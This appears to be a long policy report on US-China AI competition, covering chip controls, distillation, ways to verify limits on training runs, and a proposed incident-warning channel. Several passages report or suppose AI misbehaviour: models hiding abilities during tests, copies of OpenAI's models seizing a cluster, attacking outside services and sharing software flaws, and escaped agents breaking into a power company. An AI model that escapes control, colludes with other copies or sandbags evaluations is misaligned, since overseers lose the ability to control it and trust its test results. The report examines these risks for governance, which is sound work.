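Chinese developers stay close to their American rivals with a fraction of the compute, partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. An advisory issued on 8 September by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called their distillation "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry denied the charge and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS. Many do, but the American complaint is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

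Anthropic says it has observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blames developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's design.

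The dispute affects the length of the American lead. IFP calculates that, without distillation, a 16-fold advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months, double the present lead. American companies' defences against distillation have already helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times.

A successful crackdown could also make an American slowdown riskier. As long as Chinese developers depend on American models, they have less to copy when American progress slows. If they learn to work without those models, they will be further behind at first but better able to keep advancing during an American slowdown.

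### Would a larger lead make the United States slow down?

Amodei's September essay makes the best-known case for the controls. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep that lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Estimates of the American lead partly support this. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. If China kept going at full speed, a lead of six or seven months would not cover even one year. The 13 months that IFP expects without distillation would just about cover it, and so would the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic proposed in May. But after a year of holding back alone, the United States would have little of its lead left and would need China's agreement to continue.

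Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that when two countries are almost level, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. The paper offers no example of China accepting a limit because it was behind, and the Soviet Union accepted a cap on its missile launchers only after it had roughly caught up with the United States.

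Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, which help it keep customers if they hold back cheaper competitors. According to Global Times (2026), Anthropic charges $20 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that Claude Opus 5.5 produces, while DeepSeek charged $3.96 for its V4 Pro model. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China, and its co-founder, Jensen Huang, has been the industry's most prominent critic of the controls. Neither company is neutral, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

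The larger weakness in the idea that a lead will produce restraint is that nobody has said how big the lead would have to be. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better, which would mean that no lead is ever big enough to justify slowing down. Trump already believes that the United States is at least a year ahead, and he still rejects a slowdown. His position is the best evidence so far against the idea, although it concerns only one president.

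### Why China sees containment

Chinese officials treat the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. After BIS published the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, had already complained in September that "certain nations" were using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation.

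These officials have an obvious interest in getting the controls lifted, but the aim they describe is real. Anthropic's paper openly supports both safety talks with China and a lasting American lead over it. Lizzi Lee asks what safety cooperation would look like under such controls, and there is no good answer yet. She also observes that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

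If the two governments agreed on the same ceiling for the size of training runs and Washington kept its chip controls, American companies could build up to the ceiling at once. Chinese companies might take years to get there, and if the ceiling rose over time they might never reach it. The shared ceiling would therefore favor the United States. Lifting the controls would make the rule fairer but remove the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

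China is trying to make the controls matter less. According to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), its regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips. Huawei plans to release a training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Moonshot, which prefers to rent foreign processors, now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic argues that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls existed. That is a fair point about the government's motives, but the controls also give private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise avoid.

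China accepted the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons and the incident channel while American chip controls were in force, so the controls evidently don't prevent modest agreements. They are more likely to block a limit on development, where the size of each country's lead matters most.

### Could Washington trade chips for limits?

The two governments already bargain over technology restrictions. The Business Times described a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals to the United States. That understanding was under strain before the November rule because American officials thought shipments of rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. It did not cover AI safety. American officials kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks on AI, so China has never had to say what restraint it would offer in return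 for compute.

China would probably offer something in return for looser export controls on chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that the controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost any other issue, with the possible exception of Taiwan. However, the two main arguments for the controls conflict. One is that they preserve the American advantage in compute as a safety margin, and the other is that the United States can loosen them in exchange for an agreement, but every chip it sells to China makes the margin smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 (CFR). On IFP's figures, that many chips would increase China's compute by about two-thirds.

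Shipped chips are also a poor bargaining tool, because Washington can't take them back if China breaks its promise. Rented compute would suit a trade better, because the operators could cut off access within days if China cheated. The United States could license a fixed amount in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, and in return China could agree to report AI incidents or, if the United States offered more, to cap training runs. The licensing system created in November could serve this purpose, even though BIS designed it to keep Chinese companies out. Beijing might dislike the offer, since its developers would depend on machines that Washington could switch off.

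Washington could instead promise not to add new controls, much as it did in exchange for minerals. That would not reduce the American lead, and it might be enough to get faster incident reports from China. China would surely want more in exchange for limiting its best models.

Treasury Secretary Bessent would be well placed to make such a deal, because he leads the AI talks and, according to Politico, also pushed the November rule through, but he has shown no sign of wanting one. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents left the chip dispute unresolved. Any relaxation of the controls would also meet resistance from members of Congress such as Moolenaar, who welcomed the rule as a way of closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

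### What would settle the argument?

Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If Huawei's chips can train models near the frontier, the controls will lose much of their value, both as a safety margin and as a concession to offer China. If they can't, and Moonshot's next flagship model is delayed until mid-2027, as a person familiar with the company expects, the American lead should grow.

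A longer American lead would test Amodei's argument that a lead makes restraint possible. If the gap reached a year on Epoch AI's index and Washington began to discuss limits, that would support the argument. If American officials instead asked for a two-year lead, the argument would look like an excuse. They could make the test fairer by saying in advance how long a lead would be enough.

If China refuses to define an AI incident or stops attending the talks after the February licence deadline, and gives the chip rules as its reason, that would suggest that the controls obstruct even agreements that require little of either side. But a quarrel over tariffs or an American decision to relax the rule to secure rare earths could produce the same result, so the timing alone would be weak evidence.

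An actual offer would reveal more than any of this. Washington could offer to ease a particular control by a stated amount in return for a specific limit that both countries would keep. If China refused generous terms, the chip controls would no longer explain its reluctance.

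## Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

Each government could already check some promises about AI, but not a limit on development. Satellites can find most very large data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. To learn that, a government would need inspectors on site or monitoring equipment that nobody has yet built and tested at full scale. Both countries would also have to risk exposing some of their most valuable secrets to a rival.

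### What would each side need to know?

Suppose the two countries agreed that no developer could train a model above a certain size unless it passed agreed tests. Each would declare its large stocks of AI chips and what it was using them for, and the other would check the declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four questions:

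- Did the declared training happen as the developer described it?
- Did it follow the rules, for example by producing a model that passes the tests?
- Did the declared data centres also do work that nobody declared?
- Does the country have other large stocks of chips that it left out?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors catch nine out of ten false declarations but only three out of ten hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre.

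All four questions are mainly about chips, because chips are the AI input that is easiest to count. Algorithms and data can be stored on a few disks, and electricity has many other uses.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic design for verification in the same month as the first pause letter. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records showing how the training had produced each snapshot. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Later proposals have added many tools but mostly kept this structure.

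### Where are the chips?

New chips are the easiest to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

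That plan works less well in China, which increasingly makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories too. China would have to open those factories to a country whose export controls are meant to hold them back.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would identify many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI knows less about where the chips are. It has matched only 15% of them to particular sites, partly because it looked only for large sites.

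Declarations would have to fill the gap, but China has a special reason to leave some chips out of its list. A complete list would include any chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Beijing would probably want Washington to promise not to use the list to find and punish the suppliers.

Without needing anyone's permission, analysts can use satellite images to help check a declaration by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It fits into a fairly small building but needs cooling towers or chillers usually found on much larger buildings. With 1,000 H100s, the chillers look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and intelligence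 agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

Electricity records can also help inspectors identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and telephone exchanges have the same pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites. The records also have to come from power companies, and the Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies, so inspectors in China would be relying on evidence from the government they were checking.

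The search becomes much harder if it has to include smaller sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, and the number that draw more than 0.1 MW at between 10,000 and 30,000. Inspectors could realistically visit every site above 10 MW, but not every site above 0.1 MW.

### Could a forbidden training run stay hidden?

Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The number of chips the run needs is that total divided by the number of operations one chip can complete in the time available.

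An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume that each one runs at an average of 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 completes roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Each chip uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed for three months | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
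|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably, unless the government hid it |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Almost certainly |

Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would cap training runs at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Whether satellites could help detect violations depends largely on the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, which takes so few chips that governments would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips. The 2023 pause letter set a higher ceiling, at the level of GPT-4, but that was still too low to monitor by satellite. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 6,500 H100s running for three months.

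A cap of 10²⁷ would be much harder to break in secret. To exceed it within three months, China would need a hidden site with four times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre. Horinger would take about a year to complete a training run of that size, and Colossus 2 would take less than a month.

It is uncertain whether a government could hide a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A government could also spread the run over a year, which would take only about 8,000 chips and 8 MW, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

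These figures are rough. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a modern site could be smaller than the table suggests.

### What are the chips doing?

The simplest way to find out what happens inside a data centre is to send inspectors. They could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and seal any equipment that is supposed to be off. As a last resort, they could have the power cut. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one to see which would suit AI.

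Inspection requires no new technology, but a person walking between the racks can't tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Better verification tools would let permitted work continue, but IFP expects that a reliable agreement signed today would need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres, and warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing.

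Private companies own most large American data centres, so the United States would also need a law to let foreign inspectors in. Congress passed one for chemical plants in 1998, after the country had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

#### Security features on the chips

Many chips already have some version of secure boot, a feature that lets them run only approved system software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret digital key, so that inspectors could tell if anyone had altered the log. In principle, this would give inspectors a more detailed view than any other method.

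But the chip's owner physically holds it and has plenty of time to attack it. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions. Each country would also have to trust chips the other had designed. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would take several years to spread, because data centres would have to replace their old chips.

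#### Devices on the cables and power supply

Training splits one calculation among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. A device on the cables between them, called a network tap, could record that traffic, and inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build them together or take samples apart.

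*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that inspectors would have far fewer cables to watch. The method provides raw evidence of what a known site is doing, but it can't help find an undeclared one.

Power meters inside the building could provide a second check. If the chips consumed enough electricity for 90 days of work and the developer declared only 60, inspectors would ask about the other 30. But the estimates would need to be precise, because an error of 5% at a site the size of Horinger would hide the work of about 4,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in three months. Baker and colleagues list converting power readings into amounts of work as an unsolved problem.

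#### Re-running samples of the training

A developer normally saves copies of a model as it trains. An inspector could take one of these copies, repeat the next short stretch of training with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the next copy.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of stretches instead of the whole run. Suppose a developer has faked 5% of the stretches and the inspector picks 60. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a fake.

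The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a developer might prepare data and code that pass the check but aren't what it used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model and meters built into chips among several tools that don't yet exist at "governance grade".

Even a perfect record of a model's training wouldn't show whether the model is safe. Judging that requires tests, and a model may hide its abilities during them.

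### What could people inside the laboratories reveal?

Amodei calls his plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies "the key step for *verifiability*". The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could also learn things that meters don't record, such as how much of the company's research is now done by AI.

Enforcing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would depend on knowing what happens inside AI companies. The New Indian Express objects that such a limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built". It adds that Amodei concedes companies might get around limits on inputs such as compute. An evaluator who attends research meetings could at least notice if engineers had stopped reviewing the AI's work.

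But the plan would be very hard to extend to an agreement between the US and China. METR, the group Amodei suggests, is American, and China is unlikely to let METR's staff work inside DeepSeek. The US government would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic. In June it barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from accessing the company's newest models. China would also have to create the evaluators' role, which its current rules don't include.

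The two governments could instead use evaluators from countries they both accept, or each could appoint its own evaluators and exchange reports with the other. Exchanging reports would be easier to arrange, but a government that wanted to cheat could tell its evaluators what to write. Neither arrangement is likely to cover military laboratories.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes are easier to start because they need no new technology, and a large training run involves many people who might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 87% if 200 people know, but only about 18% if 20 do. Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer employees will need to know about a run.

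Whistleblowing would reveal more about the United States than about China. Researchers at American companies have resigned publicly over safety, and hundreds have signed petitions. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could go to prison for espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but consider the method's effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they remain.

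Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other government's consent. IFP expects the agencies to play a large part in any agreement made before better verification technology is available, and recommends that American agencies track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source, so Washington might be certain that China was cheating and still fail to convince anyone else.

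### Why can proof of compliance be dangerous?

Countries rarely agree not to arm against each other, though doing so could save them enormous sums. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the need for monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help its rival attack or overtake it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and still safe for the other, and often no such level exists.

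In the 1990s, Iraq complained that the UN inspectors searching the country for banned weapons served American intelligence. The complaint was partly true, since American officials admitted in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections as cover for spying. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors for other reasons too.

Inspections are in one respect riskier for AI than for missiles, because an inspector can't take a missile home, but anyone who copies a frontier model's parameters has the model. The training code and methods are nearly as valuable. A developer that had spent billions of dollars could lose its lead within hours, and no later penalty would undo the theft.

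A list of data centres is less sensitive, but an enemy could use it to choose what to bomb or hack. That matters if either government is considering sabotage to stop the other from building superintelligence. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and relied on deterrence to protect them.

AI is also part of the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma for any technology with both civilian and military uses: states may want to restrain the military use without losing the civilian one. The same data centre may serve a bank and an intelligence agency, so checking one customer's work could expose the other's.

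#### Checking a model without seeing it

The main technical answer is to let a computer look at the secrets and give people only the result. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. As a model trains, equipment in the developer's data centre computes a short code from the model, its data and its software. The code reveals nothing about them, but any change to them would produce a different code.
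2. The inspectors receive the code.
3. The developer later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a separate data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the code and run the agreed tests.
5. Both sides learn whether the developer passed, and nothing else.

The inspectors could keep their test questions secret too, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

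Some of the technology needed to check compliance exists. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced a feature called confidential computing, which processes encrypted data without revealing it to the machine's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on data privacy. But the institute and Anthropic were cooperating. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the technology would have to withstand two of the world's best intelligence services, each with a strong motive to break in.

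The two sides would also have to decide where to put the shared data centre and what would happen to it if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues treat both as political choices that could determine whether governments accept the scheme.

IFP also describes an inspection in which a trusted AI system would search a company's files, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory wiped. This would be more flexible than a fixed set of tests. However, both governments would have to trust the AI system, and they would be making the agreement partly because people can't yet be sure that AI systems are trustworthy.

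### What could still go undetected?

The most serious gap comes from better algorithms, which steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. A model that needs 32,000 H100s for three months today would need about 11,000 after one year and 3,600 after two. Satellites can probably find the site needed today, but the one needed in two years would probably be too small to detect. Governments could lower the cap, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

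The two governments could also try to restrict research that produces better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check compliance with such rules. Checking compliance is likely to be much harder than counting chips, because some useful experiments need little compute and a good idea can spread in a conversation.

A country could also divide its AI training among many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers could do this with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The most powerful gaming chips also complicate verification, because people own huge numbers of them and nobody tracks them.

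A government may also keep some sites secret even from most of its own officials. Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting hidden sites would be the first part of a monitoring system to fail as the necessary compute falls. The sooner tracking starts, the fewer chips anyone can hide. If every new chip went to a monitored site from the day an agreement took effect, inspectors would only have to find the old ones, which would slowly become obsolete.

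Baker and colleagues see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before many others can build similar ones. They don't expect it to hold back a given level of AI forever, but this more modest aim matches what supporters of pacing want.

Inspectors will also find things that might have an innocent explanation. Steady electricity use, for example, could come from a secret training run or a cold-storage warehouse. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation or the temporary shutdown of a site. If a country refused to cooperate, the other could treat the refusal as a violation. Each government would also need to know whether a company that broke the rules had acted alone. A prompt report from the company's own government would suggest that it had, while a failure to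 report would suggest that the government was complicit.

### Which commitments could the two countries check now?

Some commitments need almost no monitoring, while a limit on development would need nearly every method at once.

| Commitment | Main methods | Could it be checked now? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and shared testing methods | Comparison of the reports with other evidence | Well enough, because little depends on catching every omission |
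| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Tests of released models, whistleblowers and intelligence | Partly, but not in secret programmes |
| Human control of military decisions | Inspection of weapons and command systems | Hardly at all |
| Tests before release | Shared results and independent tests of released models | Mostly, but not for models kept inside a company |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Chip tracking, satellites, inspection, network and power monitoring, re-run samples | Only for very large runs, with intrusive inspection |
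| Speed limit on self-improvement | All of the methods for a cap, plus embedded evaluators | No |
| Full pause | Chip tracking, satellites and inspection | Only crudely, by shutting down data centres |

Harack and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They think countries could already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, provided the country sharing the knowledge accepted the danger that it would be misused. They think rules on the work done inside data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. If the Shenzhen understanding on military AI exists, each side will therefore mostly have to trust the other to keep it.

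The United States would start with an advantage in testing. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American experts can download them and test them however they like. Chinese experts can usually only send questions to American models over the internet, and the developer might recognise the questions as a test. If both governments required tests before release, China would have more reason to ask for better access.

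A full pause would be easier to verify than a cap if data centres shut down completely, because checking that a data centre is off is easier than checking that it is doing only permitted kinds of work. That advantage disappears if existing models keep serving customers during the pause, which governments would almost certainly want. Inspectors would then need the same tools as they would for a cap, to make sure that chips assigned to serving customers were not training something new.

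### How long would the missing tools take to build?

By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide are working on technologies for verifying an agreement. IFP reports that most of the promising ones do not yet have a working prototype.

Money is not the main obstacle. IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. A good cluster for building and attacking prototypes might cost tens of millions. Anthropic raised about a thousand times as much in a single funding round this year. A worldwide system would cost far more than the prototype cluster, and nobody has published a reliable estimate.

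IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to do the work. It would hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, receive small clusters of chips, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that someone else cheated. This is a sensible way to test equipment that governments will try to defeat. Project Vela, the American research programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests, is a precedent.

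Neither government would have to accept a slowdown to begin work on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers published on 24 November, examines which arrangements both countries could accept and how they could develop the tools together. Each side would find jointly developed equipment easier to trust than a finished device from the other. But some of the knowledge shared in the project would also help a country cheat, so each side would want to keep part of its work to itself.

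Five years of serious effort starting now would end in late 2031, but leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over their research completely by 2028. If governments wanted a limit in place by 2028, they would probably have to rely on satellites, spies, inspectors and a few simple devices on cables. They could use these to enforce a high cap on the largest training runs, but not a precise limit on how fast AI improves itself.

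## Which agreements could be reached without slowing development?

The United States and China could make at least six kinds of agreement without slowing their development of new AI models. An incident channel is the closest to being useful, because both governments already want one and mainly need to write down how it would work. An agreement to limit cyberattacks is probably the furthest away, because both countries' intelligence agencies value the access it would restrict.

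| Agreement | Shared interest | Cost to AI progress | Need for checking | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel with defined terms | Strong | None | Low | Both agreed to a channel, but neither has published a definition |
| Exchange of testing methods | Fairly strong | Small, but shared methods could help a rival | Low | Bessent expects it; China has made no public commitment |
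| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Strong | Almost none | High for secret state programmes | Trump proposed using AI to enforce the existing treaty; China promises to prevent misuse |
| Written rules on nuclear command and major military action | Strong for nuclear weapons, weaker for other forces | None | High, and mostly impossible to meet | Both published a nuclear commitment; only Bessent has described a wider one |
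| Restraint in AI attacks on critical infrastructure | Mixed | None | High | Each accuses the other of hacking |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Strong | None, but developers could release fewer models openly | Moderate | Both worry about such misuse |

### Which topics do the two countries already agree on?

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The researchers read the documents in the original languages, picked out 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI, and rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

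Researchers found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI to improve safety and consulting outside groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and disclosing information.

The two countries agreed most about ordinary product safety, which technical standards bodies can handle. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the areas of most agreement are not necessarily where talks would do the most good. For talks between governments, they recommend two harder topics: testing models for abilities that threaten national security, and keeping advanced models away from groups such as terrorists.

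The ratings are also out of date, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Their American evidence relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. They found only some Chinese concern about models escaping human control, but China's 2026 safety framework discusses that danger at length.

### What would the incident channel's text need to say?

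Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them escape and break into a Chinese power company. The power company's engineers can see an intruder using American servers, but they can't tell whether the intrusion is a runaway experiment or the start of a war.

Parts of this have already happened. IFP reports that copies of OpenAI's models took over one of the company's computing clusters in July and worked together to attack outside services. It also reports that copies of OpenAI's models exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages during training and testing, and shared information about software flaws they had found.

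Governments have written rules for a similar problem before. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to give immediate warning of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, including the accident's time, place and nature. The United States and China both joined the convention, which doesn't limit how many reactors a country may build.

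An AI version could fit on two pages. It would need to settle seven points, for which the time limits below are only examples:

1. **Trigger:** an AI system has entered computers without permission, its developer or operator can't confirm that it has stopped, and it could reach the other country. A reasonable suspicion is enough.
2. **Duty to warn:** each government warns the other about any such system that someone developed or was running on its territory.
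3. **Contacts:** each side names a technical office that answers day and night, and a second office in case the first does not.
4. **Speed:** a first warning goes out within two hours of the government learning of the escape, technical details follow within 12 hours, and a written account follows within 30 days.
5. **Contents:** the warning explains what task the agents had, which network addresses they are using, and how to recognise and block them. It does not include the model or its training code.
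6. **Response:** the other government confirms receipt, stops the agents on its own networks and keeps the evidence. It does not treat the warning as an admission of an attack.
7. **Upkeep:** the two offices exchange test messages every month and meet privately once a year to discuss late or missing warnings.

The trigger is the hardest provision to draft. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering incidents that could threaten national security. In July, officials might have argued for days about whether a break-in at Hugging Face met that standard. A trigger based on what the agents have done is easier to apply and avoids argument over whether the system counts as "super intelligence".

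According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which is weaker than requiring them to do so. His description also leaves unclear which government should give the warning if a criminal in a third country lost control of a downloaded Chinese model. Under the second point above, China would have to warn the United States once it knew, because a Chinese company had developed the model.

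The two-hour limit would achieve little if companies could wait much longer to tell their own government. If the law gave a developer 24 hours, escaped agents could operate for more than a day before the other country was told. Companies would therefore need a short reporting deadline too, though no deadline would help if the developer had not noticed the escape, as happened at OpenAI.

Technical details could do harm too. If the agents were using an unfixed software flaw, a full description would let the other country's hackers use it as well. Chinese rules from 2021 require technology companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American experts suspect that state hackers benefit. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The sender could reduce this risk by first explaining how to block the agents and describing the flaw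 only after the software's maker had released a fix.

The text should also forbid either side from following AI agents into the other's networks. An American company might be able to shut its agents down by entering the Chinese power company's computers, but Chinese engineers would see that as a second American break-in. The American company could instead send the engineers a method for shutting the agents down themselves.

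China would still want evidence that the escape was an accident. The American side could include in its first warning a short code computed from the developer's complete logs, like the codes proposed for checking models. Investigators could later use the code to confirm that nobody had altered the logs since the warning. This would make it harder to invent a cover story afterwards, but a government that had planned an attack could prepare false logs in advance.

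### Does shared safety work help a rival catch up?

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods raises an old worry about working with a rival, which is that it may learn more than the other side intended. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of technical work that countries could share. For each, they asked whether cooperation could:

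- advance the most capable AI everywhere
- help the rival more than the country that shares
- expose other secrets
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

The researchers judged verification research and common protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation. Writing protocols, including a shared definition of an AI incident, is suitable because it mostly records what both sides already know. The researchers rated shared infrastructure and testing methods as riskier. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits.

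Testing methods can reveal how to make models more capable, because testers have to find out the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since improved their products by building the same instruction into some of their models. Safety techniques have the same problem, since training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models more useful as well as safer.

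Governments can choose what to share. Bucknall and colleagues think the software for running tests and the methods for checking whether a result is reliable are mostly safe to exchange. For example, a model may score well only because the questions were in its training data. American testers could show their Chinese counterparts how to detect that without revealing their own questions about viruses or hacking. The two governments could also agree on which results should cause alarm while each kept its best techniques for getting models to produce those results secret.

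The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The United States benefited because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. It would benefit similarly today if a Chinese company learned to build a test environment that its models couldn't escape.

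The case for sharing is weaker for the best safety techniques, which developers may value as much as any other part of their models. Trump has said he doesn't want to open American AI up to China. An exchange would be more likely to keep political support in Washington if it started with test software and incident definitions.

The two countries would also need to agree on what to test for. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state think tank's 2024 safety benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American testers check whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model that refuses to name a poison could pass the Chinese test and still help a chemist solve the hard part of making one.

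### A ban on AI help with biological weapons

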